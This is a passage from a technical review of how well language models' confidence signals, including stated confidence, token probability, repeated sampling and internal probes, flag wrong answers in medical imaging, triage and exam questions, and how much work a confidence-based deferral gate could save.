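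MedGemma-4B shows the problem most clearly. Its "yes" answers were right 84% of the time, so accepting them all covers 35.2% of the slices. But the model appears to have stated higher confidence for "no", which was right only 38% of the time. As the threshold falls, the gate takes in many of these less reliable answers, and it never reaches an error rate of 20%. (The researchers inferred which answer was the more confident one from the volunteers and assumed that the same held for the patients.)

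The advantage for Gemma-4-12B was much smaller, 626 slices against 582. Confidence did better than the rule for Qwen3.6-27B, but mainly because that model's "yes" answers missed the 20% limit by a quarter of a percentage point, so dropping a few of the least confident was enough to meet it. The researchers reported no uncertainty intervals for these coverages, so neither close result reliably shows which method is better.

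The answer-only rule is a useful comparison but not a safe replacement for a gate. It depends just as much on the share of lesions, and it would accept every false alarm. A clinician would also have to check every "no" answer, which would be most of the work in a mostly healthy population.

### Small lesions

Confidence that does not identify individual errors might still fall when a lesion is hard to see. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues grouped the slices with lesions by lesion area. In the group with the smallest lesions, between 0.25 and 1 square centimeter, the models' sensitivities ranged from 3% to 46%.

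Qwen3.6-27B's sensitivity nearly doubled from the smallest lesions to the largest, but its average confidence rose only from 0.95 to 0.96. Average confidence rose from 0.93 to 0.95 for Gemma-4-12B and from 0.80 to 0.82 for GLM-4.6V-Flash, and it stayed nearly constant for the other five models. A clinician who saw these confidence scores would get little warning about the lesions the models miss most often.

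Even this small rise in confidence may come partly from Gemma-4-12B answering "yes" more often for larger lesions. Its confidence is about 0.065 higher on average when it answers "yes" than when it answers "no". If the share of "yes" answers grew by about 31 percentage points, average confidence would rise by 0.02 with no change in confidence for either answer. The averages do not rule out useful differences in confidence between slices with lesions of similar size.

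### Limits of the brain-scan results

Each model saw one slice, whereas a radiologist reads a whole scan made with several MRI sequences, which show different properties of the tissue. The labels came from outlines experts drew using several sequences, so a marked lesion may not be visible in the single image the model received. A slice without a marked lesion may still show other effects of treatment. Some answers counted as errors may therefore be reasonable, which matters most for the 5% target.

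As a partial check, the researchers repeated the test with four models on clearer cases. They kept slices with at least 4 square centimeters of marked lesion, and lesion-free slices at least 10 millimeters from any marked area. Again no threshold met the 5% target for any of the four. For all the "yes" answers together to meet an error limit $\alpha$, specificity must satisfy

$$t\ge1-\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot s$$

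To keep errors to 5% when 70% of slices showed a lesion, the four models would have needed specificities of 91% to 94%. Their actual specificities were 57% to 81%, so a few doubtful labels are unlikely to explain the failure. The results at the 20% limit were less stable. GLM-4.6V-Flash's coverage rose from 2.5% to 56% on the clearer cases, because its "yes" answers were now only just over the limit.

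The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and the researchers tested none of the leading commercial systems. The skull had been removed from the patients' images but not from the volunteers', so a model could have told the groups apart without looking at the brain. No expert checked the volunteers' slices for unexpected findings.

### Other yes-or-no questions and emergency triage

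Older commercial models had a similar problem with X-rays. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether each of 2,298 images of children's wrists showed a fracture. GPT-4o gave high confidence to most "yes" answers and low confidence to most "no" answers. Its average confidence was 56.1 when it was right and 65.4 when it was wrong.

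The answer term can explain this difference. GPT-4o answered "yes" for about 85% of the children with a fracture and 86% of those without one, so its answers were almost unrelated to whether a child had a fracture. Fractures appeared in 44% of the images. If answers to single images were equally uninformative, about 44% of the "yes" answers and 56% of the "no" answers would be right. The "yes" answers, which had higher confidence, would then be wrong more often.

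GPT-4o may also have given the probability of a fracture instead of its confidence in the answer. A "no" with a stated confidence of 10 would then mean that a fracture was unlikely, but a gate would defer the case as uncertain. Listing the confidence values separately for each answer would reveal this problem before the gate went into use.

The evidence is less direct in text tasks. Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, tested eleven models on emergency triage using 1,013 visits. They generated clinician-patient conversations from real emergency-department records and had the models predict the recorded triage level, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Each model scored every level, and its highest score served as its confidence.

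The researchers compared confidence on correct answers with confidence on severe errors, in which a model assigned level 4 or 5 to a patient recorded as level 1 or 2. For most models with enough severe errors to compare, confidence was about as high on those errors as on correct answers, or higher. A confidence gate would do little to catch these patients, who could wait for hours with an urgent condition. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, however, reported lower confidence on severe errors than on correct answers.

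This comparison cannot show whether the model's confidence depends on which answer it gives or on whether that answer is wrong. All the severe errors are answers of 4 or 5, while the correct answers can be any of the five levels. A model that was always more confident when it answered 4 would produce the same result as one that was especially confident about its errors. Distinguishing these two explanations would require comparing the severe errors with correct answers of 4 or 5. The records also deliberately over-represent urgent cases, so answers of 4 and 5 are less reliable than they would be in an ordinary emergency department.

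In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a language model predicting a complication of brain hemorrhage had an average confidence of 74.0 to 74.6 when it was right and 73.0 to 73.1 when it was wrong. The model wrongly assigned low risk to fewer patients who developed the complication than two clinicians did, but it also assigned low risk less often to patients who did not develop it. Its advantage in the first group came more from a general tendency to avoid low-risk answers than from better recognition of the patients in danger.

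A designer also cannot assume which answer a text model will favor. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly preferred "yes" and others "no" on questions about logic, though this result concerns the models' answers, not their confidence.

Confidence can still separate cases that have the same answer. In *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of climate research, a language model screened papers and rated its confidence in each decision. The researchers checked 150 of the papers it had rejected. None of the 90 high-confidence rejections was relevant, but 9 of the 60 medium-confidence ones needed further review. If confidence were unrelated to which papers needed review, the chance of all nine falling in the medium group would be about 2 in 10,000. The answer cannot explain this difference, because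 it was "reject" for all 150 papers.

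## Missing, conflicting and irrelevant patient information

A clinician would want a gate to defer a case when the case itself is uncertain, such as when a key test result is missing or the findings point to two different diagnoses. Most examination questions cannot test this because they include enough information to single out one answer. Some researchers have therefore altered cases and recorded whether the model's confidence changed. Confidence usually falls when a model is given less information about the patient, but it responds less reliably to conflicting findings and to questions with no right answer.

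### Warnings that something may be missing

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 MedMCQA questions in four versions. One version had no warning, and the other three had increasingly strong warnings, the strongest being a note that the information might not be enough for a definite diagnosis. Each time, the models gave an answer and their confidence in it.

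The table compares the version without a warning with the strongest one. The last column is calculated from the published error rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Share of errors with confidence of about 80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% → 83.6% | 80.9 → 79.8 | 20% → 17% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 80.4% | 90.9 → 89.5 | 83% → 66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% → 68.2% | 90.1 → 86.0 | 84% → 51% |
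| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% → 75.0% | 90.8 → 89.5 | 89% → 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% → 49.6% | 98.7 → 97.1 | 99% → 98% |

Every version of the questions contained the same facts, and mean confidence and accuracy barely changed between versions. Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the models fail to account for uncertainty, but a well-calibrated model should keep its confidence the same when a warning is false. The experiment therefore does not show how confidence changes when information really is missing.

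The averages also hide how the warnings affected confidence in wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini gave high confidence to 124 of its 147 errors without a warning, but to only 81 of 159 with the strongest one. A gate at 80 would therefore have caught many more errors with that warning. But the warning may also have pushed right answers below 80, and whether the gate improved overall depends on how many. Like other changes in prompt wording, a warning can change confidence even when the case stays the same.

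### Revealing a case step by step

The benchmark by Ren and colleagues does withhold information. It contains 171 synthetic patients, 231 real doctor–patient dialogues and 181 MedQA cases. The researchers revealed 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each case; the 1% level was a single exchange or sentence. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1 gave a diagnosis at every level, and their accuracy rose roughly linearly with the share of the case revealed.

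Average stated confidence rose with it. The table gives the correlation between average confidence and accuracy over the six levels, and the AUROC for single diagnoses. The MedQA rows use a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning before the number, and the other rows use one that asks only for the number.

| Model | Cases | Correlation over levels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Synthetic patients | 0.989 | 0.682 |
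| GPT-4.1 | Real dialogues | 0.981 | 0.628 |
| GPT-4.1 | MedQA | 0.987 | 0.642 |
| Llama-3.1 | Synthetic patients | 0.870 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1 | Real dialogues | 0.895 | 0.636 |
| Llama-3.1 | MedQA | 0.935 | 0.641 |

A correlation of 0.99 looks like an excellent signal, but it compares only six pairs of averages. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 10% to 60% in steps of 10 points over six levels with 100 cases each. Its confidence also rises by a fixed amount per level, but every case at the same level gets the same number. The correlation is then exactly 1, although the AUROC within each level is 0.5. As in the earlier example of easy and hard questions, mixing the levels raises the AUROC. For all 600 cases, 210 of them diagnosed correctly, it is

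$$\frac{52{,}500+\tfrac12\times11{,}900}{210\times390}\approx0.71$$

This AUROC is higher than any in the table. If the measured values also pool the six levels, much of the models' discrimination could come from differences in how much of the case they were given. The same signal would then be of little help to a hospital with complete records.

A signal of this kind can still help a system decide whether to ask another question. Ren and colleagues tested this in simulated consultations, where the system questioned a virtual patient until its confidence reached a threshold and then gave a diagnosis. With average token probability as the signal, the system stopped after an average of 5.2 utterances and was right 24% of the time. With agreement between repeated answers, it stopped after an average of 18.0 utterances and was right 30% of the time. With verbalized confidence, it stopped after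 an average of 25.0 utterances and was right 36% of the time. A different threshold would change the length of the consultations, so the signals cannot be ranked in general from these results. Even with verbalized confidence, 64% of the diagnoses were wrong after the system's confidence had reached the threshold.

MedConf, the researchers' own method, looks up the typical symptoms of the proposed disease and marks each one as supported by, missing from or contradicted by what the patient has said. The model then states a confidence based on that list. In the consultations, MedConf also reached 36% accuracy but needed only 17.8 utterances. On the benchmark, its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.80 and was higher than the best existing method's in all six combinations of model and case collection.

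### Conflicting findings

Conflicting information can be harder for a model to handle than missing information, which leaves a gap the model can detect, because a case with conflicting findings looks complete. Nazzal tested both in the pilot with gpt-4.1-nano described earlier. The 45 synthetic cases varied in how strongly the evidence favored Alzheimer-type decline or depression. Some were clear, some included findings that pointed the other way, and some left out something important, such as cognitive testing or a relative's account.

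Each combination had three cases, and the model answered each case with three different prompts. The table gives mean confidence and, where only one diagnosis was correct, the number of right answers out of nine.

| Evidence | Clear | Conflicting | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, Alzheimer-type | 85.0 (9 right) | 81.1 (9 right) | 77.8 (9 right) |
| Moderate, Alzheimer-type | 85.0 (9 right) | 72.8 (4 right) | 68.9 (7 right) |
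| Balanced | 70.0 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| Moderate, depression | 80.6 (9 right) | 75.6 (9 right) | 71.1 (9 right) |
| Strong, depression | 85.0 (9 right) | 82.8 (9 right) | 75.0 (9 right) |

Nazzal reports that, after adjustment for prompt and strength of evidence, missing information lowered confidence by 4.8 points and conflicting information had practically no effect (0.1 points). The unadjusted averages fell from 81 for clear cases to 77 for cases with conflicting information and 71 for cases with missing information.

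The adjustment has a large effect because a conflicting finding weakens the overall evidence. Nazzal scored each case by adding up the findings for one diagnosis and subtracting those for the other, so a case with 10 points for Alzheimer-type decline and 5 for depression has the same score as one with 5 and 0. The model's confidence was about the same for two such cases, so it followed the balance of the evidence, and disagreement between the findings did not lower it further.

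That would be reasonable if the findings were independent and correctly weighted, because only their balance would then matter. It is a mistake if the model makes more errors on conflicting cases than on clear ones with the same balance. The pilot offers weak evidence of this in one cell of the table, where the evidence moderately favored Alzheimer-type decline but some findings suggested depression. The model chose depression in five of nine trials, so its accuracy was 44% while its mean confidence was 73%.

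Nine trials are too few to establish that the model is overconfident on such cases. If its true accuracy were 73% and the trials were independent, it would still get four or fewer right about 7% of the time. The evidence is even weaker because the trials involve only three different cases. This cell also stands out partly because it was the worst of twelve. The result justifies writing a few hundred more cases of this kind, but it does not give a reliable error rate.

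### How a good average hides a local failure

The pilot's overall AUROC of 0.876 does not reflect this weak spot. In the table, confidence averaged 72.8 in the Alzheimer-type cell with conflicting information, where four of nine answers were right, and 71.1 in the cell with moderate evidence for depression and missing information, where all nine were right. A confidence threshold would treat these two groups much the same, although the first needs a clinician far more.

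The overall AUROC is misleading because it mostly compares errors from two cells with right answers to easier cases, for which confidence was usually higher. Five of the model's seven errors were in the conflicting Alzheimer-type cell, and the other two were in the cell with moderate Alzheimer-type evidence and missing information. Within the conflicting cell, confidence averaged 76 for the four right answers and 70 for the five wrong ones. This suggests some discrimination there too, but with only nine trials, the difference could easily be due to chance.

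In a larger evaluation, a local failure can disappear in another way. AUROC gives every wrong answer the same weight, so if a group of cases contains a share $w$ of all the errors, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=w\,A_{\text{group}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{rest}}$$

where $A_{\text{group}}$ and $A_{\text{rest}}$ are the AUROCs for errors inside and outside the group, each calculated against all the right answers. Suppose conflicting cases account for 10% of the errors and their AUROC is 0.3, so that these errors typically have higher confidence than right answers. If the AUROC for the other errors is 0.9, the overall AUROC is still 0.84. A hospital would have to calculate the figure separately for conflicting cases to find the problem, which requires someone to label those cases first.

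The balanced cases in Nazzal's pilot suggest a simpler safeguard. Each had two possible diagnoses and evidence that favored neither, so a suitable confidence would have been about 50, but the model's average was 68. The prompt also asked whether more information was needed, and the model answered yes in all 27 balanced trials. A gate could use that answer as well as the confidence score to decide when to defer. It would still make mistakes, since the model's answer to this question matched the intended one in only 84% of all trials.

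Researchers can also test models that make too few errors for an AUROC by changing the information in a case. The larger model, gpt-5.5, got all 108 trials right, but its confidence still varied with the strength of the evidence and the quality of the information.

### Questions with no right answer

When none of a question's options is right, the best response is to decline to choose. Nazzal reports that Griot and colleagues (2025) found with MetaMedQA that models can do well on standard questions but fail to recognize when the right answer is missing or the question is unanswerable. GPT-6 Sol's errors on MetaMedQA, described earlier, suggest that newer models still have this problem.

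Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested this directly with their 500 questions. They replaced the right option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted that choice as correct.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Mean confidence | Wrong with confidence of about 80 or more, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3 | 42.8% |
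| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87.1 | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 99.8 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1 | 18.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 15.6% | 97.0 | 82.8% |

Three of the five models chose the correct option less often than the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. GPT-5 was one of them, choosing it half as often as GPT-4o. Yet GPT-5 would be safer behind a gate that defers low-confidence answers. Its mean confidence was 12 points lower than on the original questions, and only 93 of its 404 wrong answers had high confidence, compared with 214 of 309 for GPT-4o. A model can therefore be poor at declining to answer and still state confidence low enough for a gate to defer the case.

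The wording of the new option may have made the models look worse than they are. A model that knew the right answer would see that it was not listed, but it would also see that the information was not insufficient, as the new option stated, because no patient information was missing from these questions. "None of the above" would have been a fairer option. MedMCQA questions also often ask for a single fact, and leaving that fact out of the options is different from lacking a finding about a patient. The two problems can look alike in rare-disease diagnosis, where the right disease may be absent from a list of candidates.

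### When physicians disagree

Some cases have no agreed answer even with all the available information. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses patient messages, online posts and short case descriptions to study how urgently people need care. It has four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department immediately. For each case that lacked a usable label, five of the twenty participating emergency physicians independently rated the urgency. They disagreed so much on 217 cases that the researchers set no single right answer for them.

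The researchers then combined GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro into a panel, with up to five answers from each model per case. More than half of the panel's answers agreed on one level in 91.2% of the disputed cases, while the physicians were comparably certain in 8.3%. A gate based on agreement between repeated answers would therefore accept many cases on which experts disagree. The panel also chose more urgent care than the physicians, by about a third of a level on average.

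The contrast between 91.2% and 8.3% overstates how certain the models were. The researchers selected these cases because the physicians disagreed, so the physicians' figure had to be low. A majority of the models' 15 answers also requires little more than agreement between two of the three models, because two models that give the same answer all five times supply 10 of the 15. Still, when each of the 12 models tested was compared with the physicians separately, its answers were generally more concentrated than the physicians' ratings.

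None of these figures involves verbalized confidence, and no one can calculate an AUROC for cases without a right answer. A hospital that wants disputed cases to go to a clinician has to check separately whether they would, for example by comparing stated confidence on disputed and undisputed cases.

Models can describe this kind of uncertainty when someone points it out. Linzmayer and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the disputed cases together with the physicians' ratings and asked what the disagreement was about. An independent emergency physician reviewed 20 of its explanations and gave all of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for identifying the key question, but agreed with the level GPT-5.4 chose in only half of the cases. In one case where they disagreed, a person had unequal pupils after a head injury. Both the model and the physician identified the key question as whether the unequal pupils were new,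 but the model recommended monitoring at home and the physician recommended an immediate emergency visit.

Telling a model that physicians disagree can also mislead it. The researchers attached invented, conflicting ratings to 20 emergencies on which all the physicians had agreed. GPT-5.4 chose a less urgent level of care for six of them. It might have made some of those errors without the ratings, but the researchers noted that it often shifted towards the less urgent care that the false ratings favored.

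### Details that should not matter

A deferral gate should give the same result when someone adds a detail that doesn't change the diagnosis. Ren and colleagues tested this on synthetic cases by repeating one or two exchanges in different words at the end of the consultation. They made three such versions of each case and compared Llama-3.1's confidence across them. The standard deviation within a case averaged 48% of the mean for verbalized confidence, 24% for agreement between answers and 15% for token probability. For a case with a mean verbalized confidence of 60, that is a standard deviation of about 29 points, enough to cross most thresholds.

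Personal details can change the answer as well as the confidence. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) inserted one sentence about the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both into 2,364 MedQA questions about adults, without changing the correct answers. Nine models answered every version ten times, with the options in a new order each time. Confidence was one minus the normalized entropy of the ten answers, so it was 1 if all ten agreed and 0 if they were spread evenly over the four options. The study did not measure verbalized confidence.

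The table shows three of the models. The first row for each gives the original values, and the other two give the changes.

| Model | Inserted sentence | Accuracy | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | None | 77.4% | 74.9 | 0.901 |
| | Heterosexual | −2.7 | −2.0 | −0.017 |
| | Homosexual | −7.2 | −5.5 | −0.032 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | None | 78.4% | 91.5 | 0.725 |
| | Heterosexual | −1.4 | +0.1 | −0.025 |
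| | Homosexual | −3.1 | −0.1 | −0.009 |
| GPT-5.1 | None | 89.2% | 92.7 | 0.801 |
| | Heterosexual | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.037 |
| | Homosexual | −1.4 | −1.3 | +0.003 |

The sentence identifying the patient as heterosexual is a control for the effect of adding any such sentence. OpenBioLLM-70B, a model with additional medical training, lost far more accuracy when the patient was identified as homosexual instead. Its AUROC also fell by more than 0.03 in all four versions that included homosexuality, and by less than 0.02 in the versions with heterosexual orientation or religion alone. Replacing "homosexual" with "gay" produced similar patterns across the models.

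OpenBioLLM's confidence fell along with its accuracy, so a gate would have deferred some of the additional errors. GPT-4.1-mini is more worrying because it made about 31 more errors per 1,000 questions when the patient was homosexual, while its mean confidence hardly changed. A gate with a fixed threshold would probably defer about as many of these patients as before and let more wrong answers through.

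GPT-5.1's AUROC rose with every insertion, by 0.021 to 0.037 in most versions but by only 0.003 when the insertion said only that the patient was homosexual. There is no clinical reason for an irrelevant sentence to make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model made about 255 errors on the original questions, which gives a standard error at chance of about 0.02, so part of the rise may be noise. Every version uses the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise than that, but the ten answers to each version also add random variation.

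Testoni and Calixto describe the overall result as a "calibration crisis", based mainly on the Brier score. OpenBioLLM's score worsened by 32% when the patient was homosexual. But the score of the baseline used earlier, a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy, would have worsened by about 20%. Much of the change could therefore come from the model making more errors, which is a serious problem in itself.

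GPT-5.1 made one of those errors on a question without answer options. It first correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to cirrhosis. After the researchers added that the patient was homosexual, it changed its answer to kidney disease caused by HIV, which nothing in the case supported, and its confidence remained high. Examination questions seldom include irrelevant details, so models may have learned to treat every sentence as a clue, but real records contain many details that have nothing to do with the current illness.

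The language of a case should not matter either. A fair test, unlike the earlier comparison of Arabic and English questions, would use the same cases in both languages and have clinicians check the translations. It would then compare the errors and the confidence at a single threshold.

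## Other confidence signals and training methods compared

Alternatives to verbalized confidence differ in the inputs and resources they require, as do methods for training a model to state better confidence scores.

| Signal | What goes in | What comes out | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | The question, sometimes with the earlier answer | A number or phrase | Any text interface | A few tokens or a second call |
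| Token probability | The tokens of the answer | A probability | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Repeated sampling | The same question, 10 to 20 times | Agreement among the answers | Any text interface | 10 to 20 full answers |
| Hybrid score | Repeated answers, each with a stated confidence | Agreement weighted by confidence | Any text interface | 10 to 20 full answers |
| Internal probe | The model's activations | An estimated chance of being right | The model itself, and answers marked right or wrong | Training, then little per answer |
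| Decision model | A question and a fixed list of options | One option, and a probability for each | A special interface | One short call |
| Trained verbalized confidence | As for verbalized confidence | A number | A model one can fine-tune, and marked answers | Training, then a few tokens |

Token probability is the alternative that takes the least computation where an interface returns it, and it beat verbalized confidence in all nine models that Bentegeac and colleagues tested on MedQA. But no option works on every kind of question. Verbalized confidence, three token-based signals and agreement between answers all failed in the MedXpertQA test by She and colleagues.

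### Asking the same question many times

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared several signals in ten open models, using 1,810 multiple-choice questions from eleven specialties. For repeated sampling, each model answered every question ten times, with the options in a new order each time. If $p_k$ is the share of answers that chose option $k$, the entropy of the answers is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

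Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two options gives 1. Lower entropy means higher confidence. Shuffling the options helps because a model that always picks the first one then looks inconsistent instead of certain.

Entropy was the strongest signal overall and worked well in nearly all the models, including the smallest. The table gives the results for two reasoning models.

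| Signal | Answers per question | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-70B | AUROC, s1.1-32B | ECE, DeepSeek-R1-70B | ECE, s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 1 | 0.661 | 0.735 | 0.168 | 0.159 |
| Likelihood of the whole answer | 1 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.097 | 0.128 |
| Features of the written reasoning | 1 | 0.793 | 0.769 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| Entropy of repeated answers | 10 | 0.837 | 0.861 | 0.051 | 0.065 |

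The two token signals are computed over the whole written answer, so they partly measure how predictable its wording is. Bentegeac and colleagues used only the probability of the option letter, which may explain why token probability did better in their study.

The third row of the table is an alternative to sampling that needs only one answer per question and no token probabilities. Testoni and Calixto counted the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in a model's reasoning, then fitted a regression to predict from these counts whether the answer was right. They fitted it on 40% of the questions and tested it on the rest, so they measured its very low ECE on questions much like those used to fit it. A hospital would need its own marked answers to do the same.

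Older models showed a similar advantage for sampling on open-ended patient scenarios. With GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama models, similarity in meaning among 15 sampled answers separated right diagnoses from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79. The similarity values bunched between 0.8 and 1.0, so they would need recalibration before anyone could read them as probabilities.

A model could separate its right answers from its wrong ones without being accurate overall. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the ten, had the highest AUROC for entropy, but it was among the worst calibrated and answered only about half of the questions in the common specialties correctly. Its answers varied more across samples when it was wrong, and entropy measures that variation.

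Sampling cannot detect an error that a model repeats every time, as DeepSeek did with four of its nine errors in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues. The earlier limit on AUROC for errors at the top of the scale also applies to agreement, and here that limit is 0.78. More repeats would help only if some of them produced a different answer.

### Combining agreement with stated confidence

A hybrid score uses both the agreement among the answers and the confidence stated with each. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, tested one on 94 quiz cases with five options each. Four models answered every case 20 times and gave a confidence each time. If option $k$ received $n_k$ of the $n$ answers, with an average stated confidence of $\bar c_k$, the score is

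$$S=\max_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,\bar c_k$$

Twenty identical answers at confidence 70 score 70, while 14 matching answers out of 20 at confidence 95 score 66.5. The stated confidences affect the ranking of cases only when they vary. If a model states 95 every time, the score ranks the cases exactly as the majority's share of the answers would.

The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

| Model | Accuracy, majority vote | First stated confidence | Average stated confidence | Majority share | Hybrid score |
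|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72.3% | 0.532 | 0.661 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 68.1% | 0.719 | 0.659 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 55.3% | 0.706 | 0.636 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 46.8% | 0.597 | 0.592 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

Gemini's first stated confidence was useless as a signal, but repeated sampling produced a good one. The 95% intervals for the first stated confidence (0.439 to 0.625) and the hybrid score (0.731 to 0.920) do not overlap. The case for repeated sampling is much weaker for the other models. GPT-5 gained 0.048 from 19 additional calls, less than the standard error of about 0.06 for an uninformative signal with so few cases. Claude's first stated confidence did better than its hybrid score.

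Han and colleagues note that the hybrid score was the only signal to reach statistical significance in GPT-4o. It did so narrowly (p = 0.04), and its AUROC was only 0.03 higher than that of the first stated number. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the researchers checked the first stated number against the model's first answer and the majority share against the majority answer, which can differ from the first. Claude's accuracy rose from 48.9% on the first answer to 55.3% by majority vote, so sampling improved its answers more clearly than its confidence.

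Twenty repeats may be more than necessary, because each model's consistency with itself hardly changed between 5 and 20 repeats. But with only five, the majority share can take only five values, which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

### Internal probes and the work they save

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) measured how many answers a hospital could accept without review, which AUROC does not show. It tested nine confidence signals in five open image-reading models on three question sets: SLAKE (CT, MRI and X-ray images), GMAI-MMBench (many kinds of medical image) and PATH-VQA (pathology).

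Four of the signals were probes. The simplest, SAPLMA, reads one layer of the model's activations, and InternalInspector reads many layers together. CCPS measures how the activations respond to small disturbances. BICR learns from the difference between activations for the real image and for a blank one. The researchers first trained all four on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs. A hospital without medical answers graded as right or wrong would also have to train its probes on non-medical questions.

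Their main measure was certified coverage, the share of new answers that passed a threshold. They set this threshold at the lowest value for which marked answers gave 95% assurance that no more than 20% of accepted answers would be wrong. The table gives results for seven of the signals, with one threshold for all five models together.

| Signal | AUROC, SLAKE | Certified coverage, SLAKE | AUROC, GMAI-MMBench | Certified coverage, GMAI-MMBench |
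|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token likelihood | 0.659 | 11.5% | 0.626 | 7.1% |
| Average token entropy | 0.658 | 11.5% | 0.625 | 7.1% |
| Probability of "True" | 0.646 | 9.9% | 0.617 | 0 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.632 | 0 | 0.557 | 0 |
| SAPLMA | 0.628 | 0 | 0.580 | 0 |
| InternalInspector | 0.681 | 7.6% | 0.603 | 0 |
| BICR | 0.695 | 6.0% | 0.627 | 2.1% |

On GMAI-MMBench, BICR and token entropy had nearly the same AUROC, but token entropy could clear more than three times as many answers, and stated confidence could clear none. On PATH-VQA, no signal could clear any answers.

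AUROC hides this difference because it counts every pair of a right and a wrong answer equally, wherever the pair falls on the scale. Suppose a model gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers. One signal gives high confidence to 15 of the right answers and the same lower value to everything else. A second signal gives low confidence to 15 of the wrong answers and the same higher value to everything else. For both signals,

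$$\mathrm{AUROC}=0.3\times1+0.7\times\tfrac12=0.65$$

With the first signal, a gate can accept 15 answers with no errors. With the second, the strictest gate accepts 85 answers, of which 35 (41%) are wrong, so no threshold meets a 20% error limit. A gate with a low error limit needs the most confident answers to be mostly correct, but a signal can have a respectable AUROC just by assigning low confidence to the worst answers.

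The low coverage in the table also comes partly from using one threshold for five models whose accuracy ranged from 31% to 72%. With a separate threshold for each model, the best signals could clear 48% to 55% of SLAKE answers from each of the three most accurate models. A hospital that uses one model should therefore look at that model's result.

### Retraining a probe on local cases

Khanmohammadi and colleagues then tested what a hospital could gain from marking its own cases. Using 1,000 marked SLAKE questions to set a threshold for the existing BICR probe gave a certified coverage of 6.8%. Training a new probe on half of those questions and setting its threshold on the other half raised this to 37.6%. On PATH-VQA, where no answers could be certified with any existing signal, a new probe and 2,500 marked questions gave a certified coverage of 11.4%.

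Labeled questions were sometimes better used to set the threshold for an existing probe than to train a new one. With 500 labeled SLAKE questions for setting the threshold, the existing BICR probe could clear 48.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers. Training a new probe left only 250 questions for the threshold, and the share of answers cleared fell to 5.1%.

A new probe might also just learn which kinds of question a model tends to get right. To check, the researchers trained a classifier on the question text alone, without the image, answer or activations. Its AUROC on SLAKE was 0.786, higher than the original BICR probe's 0.695. As in the earlier example of easy and hard questions, a score that seems to assess the answer can largely reflect the question. The retrained probe reached 0.835, only 0.049 higher than the text classifier, but its certified coverage was 37.6%, compared with 13.3% for the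 classifier. The extra information evidently helped most among the most confident answers.

None of the probes detected when a model was ignoring the image. On GMAI-MMBench, some answers stayed the same after the researchers replaced the medical image with unrelated photographs. These answers were right less often, but no probe gave them significantly lower confidence, even after retraining. The probability of "True" was the only signal that was significantly lower for these answers.

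No signal in any test could certify an error rate of 5%, partly because such a guarantee takes so much evidence. With the statistical bound used for single models, certifying a 20% limit takes roughly 40 accepted answers with no errors, a 10% limit takes 80, and a 5% limit takes 170. Each error raises the number required. With 500 marked questions for setting the threshold, a model would have to give its highest confidence to about a third of them and get every one right to certify the 5% limit.

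Two features of the test limit what it shows about hospitals. Another language model judged which answers were correct, and no clinician checked its decisions. The marked questions and the new ones were also about the same SLAKE images. When the researchers counted each image, rather than each question, as one unit of evidence, the retrained BICR probe's coverage fell from 37.6% to 30.6%, and the original probes could no longer certify anything on SLAKE.

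### Decision models

Decision models choose from a list of permitted answers and return a probability for each. TypeSafe, which develops the decision model JEV, describes a training method designed to produce calibrated probabilities.

Freyer and colleagues tested 13 models on 1,273 MedQA questions in October 2026. AUROC ranged from 0.766 to 0.901 across the models, and the error rate among answers with confidence of 0.90 or above ranged from 1.7% to 12.8%. The table also gives accuracy, coverage and price for six of the models.

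| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Coverage at 0.90 | Wrong among accepted | Price per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 89.1% | 0.895 | 77.0% | 2.7% | $0.037 |
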